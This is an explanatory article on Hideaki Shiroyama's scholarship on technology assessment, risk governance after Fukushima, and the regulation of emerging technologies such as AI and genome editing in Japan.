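# Hideaki Shiroyama on Technology Assessment and the Governance of Emerging Technologies in Japan

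## Technology assessment and why Japan never gave it a permanent body

Hideaki Shiroyama is a professor of public administration at the University of Tokyo who studies how governments deal with science and technology. Shiroyama directed the university's Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) from 2010 to 2014 and was dean of its Graduate School of Public Policy from 2014 to 2016. The Tokyo Foundation's May 2024 profile page, *Hideaki Shiroyama*, lists Shiroyama as director of the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), the university's policy research institute, and as a member of government advisory councils on higher education, nuclear safety, consumer safety, space policy, and AI and information technology.

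Much of this work starts from technology assessment (TA), the independent and wide-ranging study of what a technology is likely to do to society, good and bad, before the technology has settled into place. The fullest definition comes from Shiroyama, in *テクノロジーアセスメント及びリスクアセスメントの枠組みと体制* ("Frameworks and arrangements for technology assessment and risk assessment"), a set of slides for the AI discussions of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). There the assessor takes an independent and impartial position, identifies and analyses a technology's social effects across a broad front, benefits included, and passes the findings to citizens, politicians and officials to support their debates and decisions. Shiroyama lists six things that such an exercise can do:

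1. sort out what people know and do not know about a technology and its social effects;
2. make clear which social and policy problems the technology will raise, an "upstream" function of setting the agenda;
3. bring differing perceptions and values into view;
4. help interested parties to understand one another, work together and exchange knowledge;
5. support innovation and the design of new institutions, a "downstream" function;
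6. deepen communication with the wider public.

Risk assessment, which estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be, is narrower than technology assessment. An assessor of technology must first settle the framing, meaning which technical system and which effects to cover, and much of the rest of the assessment depends on who makes that choice.

### Thirty years of attempts

Technology assessment came to Japan from the United States. In the autumn of 1969 the Japan Techno-Economics Society, which executives of companies such as Toshiba and NEC had founded three years earlier, sent a mission there that brought back the term. Shiroyama, Yoshizawa and colleagues recount in *Activities without Institutionalization* that pollution and energy saving were the urgent problems of the day, and that the committee which took up the idea in 1970 understood it as repeated checking and regulation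 of a technology during its development and use.

The Science and Technology Agency (STA) acted first. In April 1971 its Planning Bureau set up an expert committee to develop methods through case studies of pesticides, high-rise buildings and computer-aided intelligence. The pesticide study listed the labour that pesticides save as a harm to farmers, because young workers would leave, families would break up and the community would suffer. It also predicted that traditional village arts would decline. Yet it listed the surplus labour that pesticides create as a benefit to society, along with a fall in infectious diseases. The study was meant to develop a method, and Shiroyama and colleagues found no sign that it was used in any decision on agriculture.

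In 1973 the agency tried the method on its own policy areas. The Planning Bureau feared resistance from the bureaus in charge of nuclear and space policy, so five bureaus each assessed their own projects, and the exercise became merely a way to account for work already under way. One member of the Planning Bureau later admitted that nobody there had taken it very seriously, since it had no link to policymaking. In 1977 and 1978 an STA official lobbied members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, for a body like the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. It had never occurred to them that the Diet might do such work. The agency then gave up its case studies as well.

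The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had a similar experience. It announced in March 1973 that it would assess as many of its research projects as possible, and from 1974 it paid outside institutions to assess the Sunshine Project, its programme for solar, geothermal, coal and hydrogen energy. The team on solar energy argued that if the aim was to save resources and protect the environment, the project should also cover insulation and lower electricity use. The project was funding research on solar-powered air conditioning but not on houses that would need no air conditioning. MITI had no procedure for acting on such a finding and made little use of it.

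Politicians became interested later, because of trade friction. A 1987 dispute with the United States over a research agreement persuaded some of them that Japan needed a national technology strategy, and in June 1994 about 150 Diet members from several parties formed an association on science and technology policy. The association tried in 1995 and 1997 to submit a bill for a parliamentary assessment office, but neither attempt produced a law. It dissolved in 2002.

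### Explaining the failure

In *Limits of Past Practices and Possible Future Institutionalization of TA in Japan*, Shiroyama gives three reasons why Japan never set up a permanent body for technology assessment. First, the Diet had little interest. Even in the 1990s, when politicians bargained with the bureaucracy, they cared less about an assessment office than about the Science and Technology Basic Law, which the same cross-party movement helped to pass in 1995. Second, the method was flawed. Assessors in the 1970s used an engineering concept called the "total system", a single self-contained model meant to include the values of every actor. They had to quantify these values and combine them on one scale, which tended to exclude anything that didn't fit, including the possibility that people see the problem itself differently. Third, nobody had built a mechanism for feeding results back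 into policy.

Some of these reasons explain more than others. The pesticide and solar studies were broad, and the solar team had asked the sort of question a narrow method would miss, yet officials used neither study. The lack of a route into policy explains this better than the total system does. Weak interest in the Diet explains why there was no parliamentary office, but hardly explains what happened inside the ministries.

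Other scholars emphasize different causes, several of which Nakayama (2024) collects in *先端科学技術政策におけるテクノロジー・アセスメントの法制度設計に関する一考察* ("A study of the legal design of technology assessment in advanced science and technology policy"). Tadashi Kobayashi argued in 2020 that Japanese practitioners had mistaken assessment for a technical means of avoiding conflicts of value and political bargaining, when it actually brings both into the open. On this view, the total system was a symptom of that misunderstanding. A 2000 study by the STA's own policy institute adds resistance from promoters of technology, heavy costs with unclear benefits, and two causes from outside government, the easing of the pollution crisis and the oil shock. Shiroyama's three reasons do not cover such outside events. The oil shock may well have weakened the STA's commitment to assessment, though it did not stop MITI, which began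 its energy assessments the year after.

Go Yoshizawa's 2009 history is harder to use as a check on Shiroyama's account, because Shiroyama relies on it for much of the story and the two wrote together. Nakayama quotes Yoshizawa as criticizing the quality of the assessments as much as the institutions. Yoshizawa argued that the assessments, scattered across various agencies, lacked an overview of the problem and gave too little attention to uncertainty and the diversity of values, so they met neither policymakers' needs nor the public's expectations.

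### Appropriate distance

Shiroyama uses the term "appropriate distance" for the problem of how closely to tie an assessment to policymaking. Officials ignore the result if the tie is too loose, but when it is too tight, the organisers start to leave out whatever doesn't fit the decision.

The idea grew out of two consensus conferences on genetically modified (GM) crops. In this format, which Japan borrowed from Denmark, a panel of lay citizens questions experts and then writes a report. A society under the agriculture ministry held the national conference in 2000, as part of a research programme that took up citizens' proposals. The ministry was funding a study whose outcome it could not foresee and did not want the conclusions to restrict its policy, so the panel could influence little beyond research topics. The citizens still discussed health, labelling, ecosystems, the future of Japanese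 farming, world food supply, and the gap between rich and poor countries. The conference led to a research programme to monitor GM crops, which began in 2001.

Hokkaido's government was closer to a decision when it held its own conference. It was reviewing an ordinance on growing GM crops in the open and wanted the panel's views. One scholar who studied the conference described it as the first in Japan formally connected to a local government's decision-making. Shiroyama thought such a direct link risked narrowing the range of effects discussed.

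The comparison only modestly supports this worry. The Hokkaido panel focused on the interests of local consumers and producers and on what GM crops meant for the region's farming, and its list of issues omits world food supply. But the panel also raised bioethics and called for an independent organisation to test safety. A regional government reviewing a regional ordinance would probably have produced a local agenda at any distance.

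An older and better case for the idea is the committee on nuclear power that the National Institute for Research Advancement, a think tank serving the whole government, set up in 1975. Its members favoured nuclear power but regretted that earlier plans had rested on optimistic assumptions. Their 1977 report covered waste, environment, safety and public acceptance as well as engineering. Key figures from MITI joined the successor committee, and the ministry used the results to reorient its policy on light-water reactors and reprocessing. Shiroyama and colleagues say the work was flexible because it was ad hoc and took place outside the usual circle of energy policy. It is the one early assessment in their account that combined a wide scope with a clear effect on national policy.

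### The nanotechnology project

From October 2007 to March 2011 Shiroyama was able to practise assessment as well as study it, in a project funded by the public Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX). The project aimed to develop assessment methods and establish them permanently in Japan. Tatsujiro Suzuki led it until January 2010, when he left for the Atomic Energy Commission and Shiroyama took over, with Yoshizawa as deputy. Shiroyama's final report, *先進技術の社会影響評価（テクノロジーアセスメント）手法の開発と社会への定着* ("Developing methods of technology assessment for advanced technologies and establishing them in society"), describes unusually frankly what went wrong.

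The main subject was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The researchers began by interviewing people and using the interviews to draw cognitive maps, which are diagrams of how each person connects causes, effects and aims. The maps showed differences in perception and actors the team had overlooked. But they took too much time and labour for a quick assessment, so the three practical teams switched to less demanding methods.

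The medical team soon found "nanotechnology in medicine" too vague a topic. After 19 interviews it settled on drug delivery systems, chiefly for treating cancer. These systems use tiny carriers to take a drug to its target. The team then held three round tables, each with six experts and interested parties. They discussed cooperation between disciplines and with industry, testing safety and effectiveness, and involving the public in research. The participants wrote the conclusions themselves and had to agree on them.

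The food team meant to study labelling, but widened its scope after foreign advisers objected. When it brought food technologists and consumer specialists together in September 2009, neither group could say exactly what counted as food nanotechnology, because there was no agreed definition. The energy team chose energy-saving houses. In two workshops, its participants heard experts, debated among themselves and then ranked statements by how much they agreed with them. The researchers used the rankings to plot which participants had similar views. The main lesson was that people can say what they need from a house only when they have a particular place in mind, so the team moved its work to the city of Kashiwa.

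Quick "mini assessments" of carbon nanotubes and synthetic biology became public reports. The one on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, was never published, after an outside reviewer judged it no more informative than a magazine article and objected that it listed possibilities without saying how likely each was. The team also invited young scientists and engineers around Tokyo to propose topics and carry out assessments with its help, but nobody applied.

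The project did not create an assessment body, and its members had not expected to in three and a half years. They lobbied the education ministry, the Science Council of Japan (the national academy) and the government's top science council, and reported that their ideas appeared in policy documents from all three and then in the government's Fourth Science and Technology Basic Plan. The mention in the plan is a real result, but the claim that their lobbying produced it is their own. They also concluded that, outside food, nanotechnology had not necessarily been the best topic for making an impression on Japanese society.

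### Four options and what became of them

The change of government in September 2009 seemed to offer an opening, because the new administration wanted to strengthen politicians against the bureaucracy. Shiroyama proposed four compatible ways to institutionalize assessment. PARI's *技術と社会をつなぐネットワーク構築を* ("Build networks that connect technology and society"), a short proposal from the unit he headed, contains the same four.

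- **A state body.** The Diet could set one up, or the Cabinet Office could house one with autonomy like that of the Science Council.
- **A dedicated fund.** The Cabinet would pay universities, research centres and nonprofits to carry out assessments across ministry lines. Since assessment is routine work, the fund should not select projects for their novelty, as research funders do.
- **Initiatives by research organisations.** Those developing technologies would assess them too, with some guaranteed public money and a variety of funders to protect their independence.
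- **An international body.** Japan could take the lead in founding an Asian centre.

The fund was modelled on an American law on nanotechnology research that provides money for work on ELSI, the ethical, legal and social issues a technology raises. The term goes back to the Human Genome Project, which from 1990 spent 3 to 5 per cent of its research budget on such questions. By March 2011 the RISTEX team had five options. It had split the option of a state body into three (the Diet, the Cabinet Office and the Science Council), kept the fund and the research organisations, and dropped the Asian centre.

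The state did not create a technology assessment body, and the government that had provided the opening lost power at the end of 2012. Moniz and Okuwada (2016), in *Technology Assessment in Japan and Europe*, counted the Diet's independent inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident as formal technology assessment. The National Diet Library was also doing related work, but the Diet still had no technology assessment unit. Shiroyama and Matsuo (2024), in *Technology assessment and TA-like activities in Japan*, reported that Japan still had not institutionalized the practice. They found that networks of many actors were doing it instead, citing the recent assessment of AI and ELSI work at RISTEX and the universities, and concluded that Japan was entering a "Third Generation of TA".

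The RISTEX team had coined its "third generation" label more than a decade earlier. The first generation was assessment by experts, the second by citizen panels, and the third by networks. According to the final report, the team wanted to present technology assessment as something new because some people in Japan still regarded it as old and failed. Networks were also the realistic choice, because the team had no prospective sponsor for a dedicated body. So the 2024 conclusion is partly an observation and partly a case of two team members continuing their earlier campaign.

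Of the four options, the fund has come closest to being realised, though in an altered form. *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築* ("Rebuilding the science and technology policy system to address social challenges"), a Tokyo Foundation report by Shiroyama, Kishimoto and colleagues (2024), describes how research funders increasingly require attention to ELSI. The government's Moonshot programme for high-risk research has an ELSI subcommittee chaired by the director of RISTEX, and for two of its nine goals the programme directors require ELSI work from the call for proposals onward. In the same report, Makiko Matsuo writes that methods for evaluating social effects remain unsettled and that no uniform method could exist. The cross-ministry fund planned in 2010 would have supported assessment in its own right, whereas an ELSI requirement attaches the work to a project that someone has already decided to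 pursue.

Atsuo Kishimoto's chapter shows that self-assessment has improved little since 1973. Since 2007, Japanese ministries have had to assess the effects of new regulations in advance, and they publish more than a hundred of these assessments a year. But each ministry examines its own rules, and there is no independent body to send back a poor analysis. The ministries seldom quantify costs or benefits, and they write the assessment after the content of the rule is fixed.

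The most developed rival to Shiroyama's options is Nakayama's proposal for a statute modelled on environmental impact assessment. Laws for individual technologies take years to pass, and a general duty to assess would let regulators gather information in the meantime. This would include a running record of what nobody yet knows, which Nakayama calls "uncertainty assessment". Developers would carry out and pay for the work, since they stand to profit and hold the data. To keep them honest, the statute would include penalties for deliberate or grossly negligent faults, and a public testing institute would review their work. Licensing authorities would weigh the results when deciding what to permit.

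Shiroyama looks for independence in the assessor's position and funding, whereas Nakayama would let developers assess their own technologies and rely on law to correct for their interest. A statute would supply the feedback that the studies of the 1970s lacked. But it would also place assessment very close to a decision, where Shiroyama expects its scope to shrink, and developers who know that a licence depends on the result have good reason to frame the assessment narrowly. Nakayama's outside reviewer would address this problem only if the reviewer could question what the developer left out as well as check what the developer included. The proposal also leaves open which technologies count as "advanced" enough for the duty to apply.

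## How to weigh risks, benefits and uncertainty

A technology assessment describes what a technology might do, but somebody must still decide how much risk to accept. Shiroyama calls this work risk governance. It combines risk assessment with risk management, which means deciding what level of risk to allow, given the benefits, the costs and who bears them. *Governance of Science and Technology* (Shiroyama, 2007), a symposium paper, gives the fullest account in English, and later slides repeat its argument with few changes.

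### From the choice of harm to the line

The assessor first chooses what to count, and the result depends on whether that is deaths alone or also injuries and illnesses. The assessor then uses data from epidemiology and animal experiments, but may still have to extrapolate, for instance to very low doses of radiation. Shiroyama stresses how much discretion this leaves in *リスクガバナンスの制度設計と運用上の課題* ("Problems in the design and operation of risk governance"), a set of slides comparing food and nuclear safety. Assessment is therefore not purely scientific, even before anyone weighs the benefits.

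The next step is to multiply the probability of the harm by its magnitude. As an illustration, take two imaginary power plants. One has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and the other has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000:

- 1/1,000 × 10 = 0.01 expected deaths a year
- 1/1,000,000 × 10,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

The products are equal, but over a century the first plant has about a 1-in-10 chance of killing anyone, and the second about 1 in 10,000.

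Shiroyama asks whether an assessor should treat the large disaster as different in kind, but leaves the question open. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson thought not. Kishimoto (2018), in *原発差止めとリスク認知の関係* ("Nuclear injunctions and risk perception"), quotes Wilson's 1979 remark that society has a "quirk" of worrying more about rare large accidents than about numerous small ones that kill more people in total. On this view the two plants are equally dangerous. But a death count omits much of the harm that 10,000 deaths at once would do, such as overwhelming hospitals and emptying a town. An assessor who counted those harms too would rate the second plant as worse without a special rule for disasters. Even then, arithmetic cannot settle whether a death should weigh more because many others die in the same accident.

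The first estimate is also easier to check than the second. If 400 plants of the first type ran for ten years, about four accidents would happen, enough to show whether the estimate was roughly right. The same number of plants of the second type would almost certainly have no accidents in that time, so the second estimate depends on a model.

Shiroyama argues that we cannot explain why society accepts cars, which are very dangerous in numerical terms, without considering their benefits. Society may still reject a technology with large total benefits if they go mainly to one group. Shiroyama gives this as one reason why people have been slow to accept nuclear power and genetically modified food despite their low assessed risks, since companies are, or are thought to be, the direct beneficiaries. The comparison with cars is imperfect because drivers choose to drive, while people living near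 a reactor may have had no say.

The risk manager draws the line only after that, also taking into account the expense and political difficulty of enforcing it. The information available at this point is often slanted. A company may hide a risk to protect its investment, while opponents, who may include its competitors, may exaggerate the danger. Developers complain that assessors dwell on risks, but they overstate the benefits when they want research money.

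Reducing one risk can raise another. A lighter car burns less fuel but protects its passengers less in a crash. Shiroyama's most serious example is the infection of Japanese haemophiliacs with HIV through unheated blood products. A court convicted a ministry division chief because the switch to safer, heated products came too late. Shiroyama points out that even before heated products were in general use, officials could have gone back to an older treatment, cryoprecipitate, as some professional organisations urged. They seem to have judged that the effectiveness and convenience of the unheated products outweighed the risk, which they disastrously underestimated.

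### Shifting benefits and overriding values

The balance of risks and benefits can change even when the technology stays the same. At first, nuclear power offered Japan a supply of energy but carried a safety risk. Internationally, it also reduced dependence on Middle Eastern oil and raised the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Once global warming became a public concern, its low carbon emissions counted as a further benefit, while coal's high emissions counted against it. But when oil prices rose and governments worried about energy security, coal gained a benefit because its mines are spread relatively widely around the world.

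People can therefore agree on a technology for different reasons. Shiroyama uses the Japanese phrase "same bed, different dreams" for such coalitions. One group may support nuclear power to limit warming and another to secure energy supplies.

Shiroyama describes human rights and human dignity as a "trump card" that can override any balance of risks and benefits. For example, someone who gives animals the same kind of rights as humans will reject an animal experiment whatever its benefits, while someone who wants to minimise suffering will accept one that is essential to science, provided that the researchers reduce the pain as far as they can.

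People can also disagree about what human dignity requires, even when they treat it as a trump card. Shiroyama compares how France and the Netherlands, both appealing to human dignity, treated lawsuits by children who claimed damages for having been born with a disability. France banned the lawsuits on the ground that they implied some lives have no value. The Netherlands allowed them because Dutch thinking linked dignity to giving people the means to live fully.

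### Three types of uncertainty

In the slides for the communications ministry, Shiroyama names three types of uncertainty without defining them. In their usual senses they are:

- **Statistical uncertainty:** people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities, with some margin of error.
- **Scenario uncertainty:** people can describe what might happen but cannot say how likely it is.
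- **Acknowledged ignorance:** people know that they do not understand the matter well enough even to list the possibilities.

Multiplying probability by magnitude works only for the first type. For the others, Shiroyama describes two attitudes. Under the precautionary principle, a government acts before it is sure of the danger, because the damage could be enormous. Under a no-regret policy, it takes only measures that would be worthwhile even if the harm never occurred. Shiroyama says that choosing between them is a policy choice for society, and he does not recommend either.

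### The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

Shiroyama has applied these ideas most thoroughly to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which followed the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The main account is in *Nuclear Safety Regulation in Japan and Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Shiroyama, 2015).

In February 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers would start from historical tsunamis, vary the parameters, and calculate the water level a plant should withstand. All the power companies with nuclear plants based voluntary measures on this method. That August the government's Earthquake Research Committee, led mainly by scientists, warned that earthquakes at the ocean plate boundary could be stronger than any in the historical record. New studies of sediment left by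 the tsunami of 869 then led some experts to predict higher waves on the Fukushima coast.

The engineers had treated the problem as statistical uncertainty around a known past, while the scientists were describing scenario uncertainty, in which the past was a poor guide. Tsunami experts came to stress that predictions were unreliable and that seawalls could guarantee little, but Shiroyama found that the nuclear safety community never came to share this sense of uncertainty.

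The Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked the work of the ministries that regulated reactors, had a chance to respond in September 2006, when it revised its guide to earthquake-resistant design after five years of study. Some members of the drafting subcommittee said tsunamis needed particular attention, but the final guide put them among the "accompanying phenomena" of earthquakes. It required plants to withstand a tsunami that one could "reasonably" expect with "very low probability", and gave no figure for either term. In July 2007 an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant harder than its designers had assumed, which made work on shaking more urgent.

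Accident analysis also had a gap. Japan introduced plans for severe accidents in 1992 but left them to the operators as a voluntary effort. These plans relied on probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how likely different chains of failures are. In line with the operators' wishes, the analysis covered only internal events, meaning failures that start inside the plant. It excluded earthquakes and other external events because the operators worried about public acceptance near their sites and because such events were technically hard to evaluate. This choice of scope left the relevant danger out of the probability calculations.

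The scope of the analysis did widen for a while, gradually taking in external events such as fires, as operators voluntarily reviewed their plants every ten years and regulators commented informally. Then, in 2002, it emerged that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had concealed cracks in its reactors. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, made the reviews compulsory but lacked the expertise to include the probabilistic part, so it left that part voluntary and stopped commenting on it. The scope then stopped widening, and a reform intended to tighten regulation had weakened it in the area that later mattered most.

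Shiroyama (2013), in *Perspectives on Complex Risk Governance and Fukushima Accident*, contrasts this engineering approach with that of security experts, who imagine a scenario and work out how to cope with it, however unlikely it seems. Their approach would have helped with tsunamis, but it raises the problem of deciding which scenarios to include. Shiroyama gives the example of poison gas from a chemical plant killing the operators of a nearby reactor.

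### Communication or capture?

Shiroyama draws two main lessons. The first is that fields failed to communicate with each other. Japan had no "antenna" to pick up new findings in one expert community and carry them to another. The second is that the operators' voluntary safety efforts were too slow.

The best evidence for the first comes from December 2010, three months before the accident. An organisation that gave the regulator technical support published a study showing that a tsunami above a certain height would very probably melt a reactor core. According to Shiroyama, the results did not reach the regulator. Industry pressure does not easily explain this, since the study came from the regulatory side.

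Poor communication explains less of the operators' failure, because they knew of the new findings but did not act on them in time. The electricity industry had paid for the civil engineers' studies, and power companies had contacted researchers working on the tsunami of 869. Katsuta and Suzuki (2020), in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, report that the Diet's investigation commission blamed "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the body that should oversee it. The exclusion of earthquakes to suit the operators fits that diagnosis well. Shiroyama's second lesson overlaps with the commission's diagnosis but puts more weight on the regulator's lack of knowledge. In Shiroyama's view, the regulator followed recent research less closely than the companies did and should have commissioned the tsunami studies itself.

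The concern with communication was also part of a wider framework. RIETI's *SHIROYAMA Hideaki*, a profile from a Japanese economic research institute, lists a 2012 paper on governance for sustainability that he wrote with Masaru Yarime, Makiko Matsuo and others. They argued that governing risk requires both gathering information about a wider range of risks ("knowledge integration") and giving the parties ways to cooperate ("multi-actor governance"). They checked the framework against an international scheme to reduce deforestation and the management of phosphorus. At Fukushima, much of the knowledge existed, but no body was able to bring it together and make the operators act.

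### Independence and capacity

Japan had responded to earlier nuclear accidents by reorganising its regulators. A radiation leak from the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* in 1974 led to the creation of the Nuclear Safety Commission. After an accident at a fuel plant killed two workers in 1999, the government set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, but placed it under the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, followed Shiroyama in dividing this history into three periods in its account of the Fukushima accident.

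In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission with power to make decisions. Shiroyama accepted that independence was necessary but argued that a regulator must also be able to judge for itself. Before the reform, about 1,700 people worked on nuclear safety in 13 Japanese organisations, compared with some 3,000 in a single commission in the United States. The staff whom Japanese regulators had recruited from manufacturers knew particular parts of the technology but often lacked the skill to regulate a whole plant or stand up to an operator. Morimoto and Sawada went further in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, arguing that improving the expertise of the regulator's senior managers was urgent but changing its form was not.

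The American regulator can hire from the Navy, which trains nuclear specialists outside the power companies. Japan has no nuclear navy, so Shiroyama proposed a career path for risk managers who would gain experience in several fields. This would also address a weakness of the new authority, which combined responsibility for nuclear safety and security but had none for research on earthquakes, tsunamis or volcanoes. The merger alone could not give it a way to pick up new findings from those fields. Concern about complacency also continued after the authority was created. An independent investigation ten years after the accident warned of a new "safety myth" in its conclusion, published by the International House of Japan (2026).

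### Push, pull and the dual system

Shiroyama pairs risk governance with innovation governance, which concerns how a society gets useful technology. Good governance balances technology push, in which researchers develop something new that creates its own demand, with demand pull, in which users' needs guide development. Innovation governance also affects safety, because risk assessment needs experiments and people trained to do them. Shiroyama notes that strict rules in Japan have sometimes forced applicants for safety approval to rely on foreign data.

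Shiroyama's 2017 slides, *The Challenge of Governance in an Era of Rapid Technological Innovation*, use nuclear power and space as their main examples. Both had what the historian Hitoshi Yoshioka called a "dual system", in which two rival groups of public bodies and their partners developed the same field.

In nuclear power, the Science and Technology Agency and its institutes worked on reprocessing fuel and on fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry and the power companies imported light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type. The breeder was a clear case of push. In 1967 planners said it would become the mainstream reactor and aimed to have it ready by the end of the 1980s. Its prototype, Monju, leaked sodium in 1995, and the utilities' attitude changed. The government decided in December 2016 to close it.

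In space policy, the Science and Technology Agency sided with the users. Its space agency used American rocket technology to launch satellites for communications, broadcasting and weather forecasting, while a rival institute that began at the University of Tokyo built its own rockets for science. In 1990, a trade agreement with the United States opened government purchases of practical satellites to foreign bidders, which pushed the space agency back towards research. The two bodies merged in 2003, and the Basic Space Law of 2008 turned policy towards practical uses again, now including security.

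Risk management was part of nuclear policy from the start. In space policy it became important only with the debate over a law on private space activities, which the government submitted in 2016. The national space agency had the expertise to check launches, but officials then had to ask whether it could help regulate an industry it was also promoting. Nuclear regulators had faced the same conflict between regulation and promotion.

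The dual system duplicated work, but it had a safety advantage because the nuclear research institutes employed specialists who did not depend on the power companies. The institutes' safety research was Japan's nearest equivalent to the US Navy as a source of regulators, but it shrank as the system weakened and science policy favoured research with practical applications.

### The missing decision rule

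Shiroyama's steps set out what a decision-maker should consider, but they do not specify how much energy security is worth 0.01 expected deaths a year, how unequal a distribution of risks may be, when to prefer precaution to a no-regret policy, or which values count as trump cards.

Shiroyama focuses on who should decide. The slides on food and nuclear safety compare three arrangements. Before 2012, ministries both assessed and managed nuclear risks, and the Nuclear Safety Commission checked their work. In food safety, the government gave assessment to a separate commission of experts after Japan found mad cow disease in 2001, and left management to the ministries. This separation was meant to expose policy judgements hidden in scientific advice. In practice, the ministries wanted the experts' endorsement to shield them from blame, and they framed the question for the commission to get it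 when Japan reopened its market to American beef. The Nuclear Regulation Authority both assesses and manages risks, which makes responsibility clearer but leaves an expert body to make decisions that science alone cannot justify.

Shiroyama insists that independence is not the same as neutrality. In a discussion recorded in *Governance of Nuclear and Space Technologies in Post-War Japan* (Shiroyama 2017), he said that risk management "inevitably involves politics" because any policy distributes risks and benefits unevenly. The regulator therefore needs legitimacy from dialogue with the people affected. But according to the slides, it remains unclear how the authority should handle matters beyond probability, and dialogue may end in disagreement. The "same bed, different dreams" approach helps only when people with different aims happen to favour the same choice.

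No formula could settle these conflicts for every society, so a procedural answer is reasonable, but it needs a minimum standard. The standard Kishimoto suggests in *科学と政策の間をつなぐために* ("Bridging science and policy") is that officials should stop pretending that science has decided, stop falling back on "we don't know" or "it was a political decision", and explain how they got from the science to the decision. The 2006 guide did not meet this standard for tsunamis. It required protection down to a "very low probability" without saying how low, so nobody could tell where the cutoff was.

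## Governing emerging technologies and the AI work of the Institute for Future Initiatives

Nuclear regulators had decades to study light-water reactors and still overlooked the danger from tsunamis. Governments have much less time to learn about AI or genome editing, and no single regulator covers all the uses of either. In March 2023 Shiroyama compared the two fields in a working paper, *新興技術ガバナンスの構造* ("Governance structure of emerging technologies"), and identified five problems:

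1. The technologies develop faster than rules can follow, which scholars call the pacing problem.
2. Their uses spread. Biotechnology moved from food and medicine into energy, while AI is entering many fields at once.
3. Concerns widen. The early debate on biotechnology was about safe experiments, but people now also ask about ecosystems, fairness, security and the climate.
4. Agreement on principles does not put them into practice, which takes knowledge of the setting where people use the technology.
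5. The technologies converge. AI speeds up biotechnology, which can hasten the design of medicines but also of biological weapons.

Shiroyama's approach combines foresight with soft law, uses both rules for particular fields and rules for whole technologies, draws on many disciplines, and adds mechanisms to make sure people act on principles.

### Acting early without knowing enough

Foresight includes "horizon scanning", a systematic search for early signs of change. Foresight is limited by a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can still steer a young technology but does not know what effects it will have, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change. Shiroyama concludes that governments should detect problems as early as they can and have a way to use what they learn to adjust how people use the technology.

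The best example in the working paper is iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition. In 2016 it had no policy on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. When the University of Minnesota proposed a project on them, iGEM's safety committee examined a wide range of issues with students and others. It published a policy in February 2017 and revised it in May 2019.

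Soft law (non-binding guidance such as principles and guidelines) suits this way of working because its makers can revise it quickly. Shiroyama adds that it is flexible, leaves room for innovation and can build real agreement. But nobody can compel compliance, the process behind it may lack legitimacy, and it tends to be less predictable and transparent than hard law (binding legislation and regulation). The iGEM case makes soft law look stronger than it usually is, because the organisers of a competition set the terms of entry, a power that a government issuing guidelines to companies lacks.

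### Vertical hard law and horizontal soft law

Vertical rules govern one field of use, such as medicine or transport, while horizontal rules govern one technology across all its uses. Most regulation has been vertical, and it has usually been hard law where safety matters most, as in food and health.

The United States and the European Union have disagreed about horizontal hard law twice, first over gene technology. In 1986 the US government decided to regulate genetically modified products under existing laws, reasoning that genetic modification carries no special risk and that only the product matters. In the European Commission, the research directorate agreed, but the environment directorate argued that modified products differ in kind from conventional ones. The environment directorate won, and the EU adopted a directive that covered the release of modified organisms whatever their use.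 The disagreement persisted when genome editing arrived. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that genome-edited crops count as genetically modified organisms.

AI regulation followed a similar pattern. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law that would apply across fields of use. The United States published two soft-law documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022 and a risk management framework in January 2023.

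Shiroyama argues for pairing horizontal soft law with vertical hard law, starting from the fact that the vertical laws already exist. For instance, a hospital that uses AI to read scans must already obey the law on medical devices. A second binding law on AI in general might contradict that law, whereas general principles on transparency or fairness can guide the medical regulator without overruling it. Shiroyama suggests that horizontal soft law has been a realistic way to avoid excessive conflict between the two approaches. Japan has stayed close to this pattern. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published by the American think tank CSIS, describes the country's policy as still based on the existing legal framework after the AI Promotion Act of May 2025.

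The history of gene technology supports this argument only in part. The dispute was serious. In 1999 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified products, and several international organisations took up the question of food safety in parallel. But the dispute was between governments with different philosophies, whereas the pairing is meant to resolve conflicts between two sets of rules in the same place. Shiroyama also does not compare how well the American and European systems protected people or the environment.

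The pairing also leaves a gap, because a general-purpose chatbot belongs to no single field and vertical law may miss some of its uses. Shiroyama expects general-purpose technologies to make horizontal regulation more important, as a way of regulating infrastructure that all of society shares. He leaves open what determines the mix of horizontal and vertical regulation in a particular country.

The EU has kept the AI Act, the horizontal hard law it adopted in 2024. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026. The postponement illustrates the pacing problem, but the ban shows that legislators can also use hard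 law to respond fairly quickly to a specific harm.

### From principles to practice

Addressing a wider range of concerns requires involving a wider range of people. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, about 140 biologists, lawyers, doctors, journalists and officials agreed on how to contain experiments with recombinant DNA. Critics objected that the participants considered too few risks, and that they included few Europeans, nobody from developing countries and no social scientists. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, made a similar complaint about the 2015 international summit on human genome editing, where scientists focused on technical questions. Both criticisms concern how the issues were framed, which is also a problem in technology assessment.

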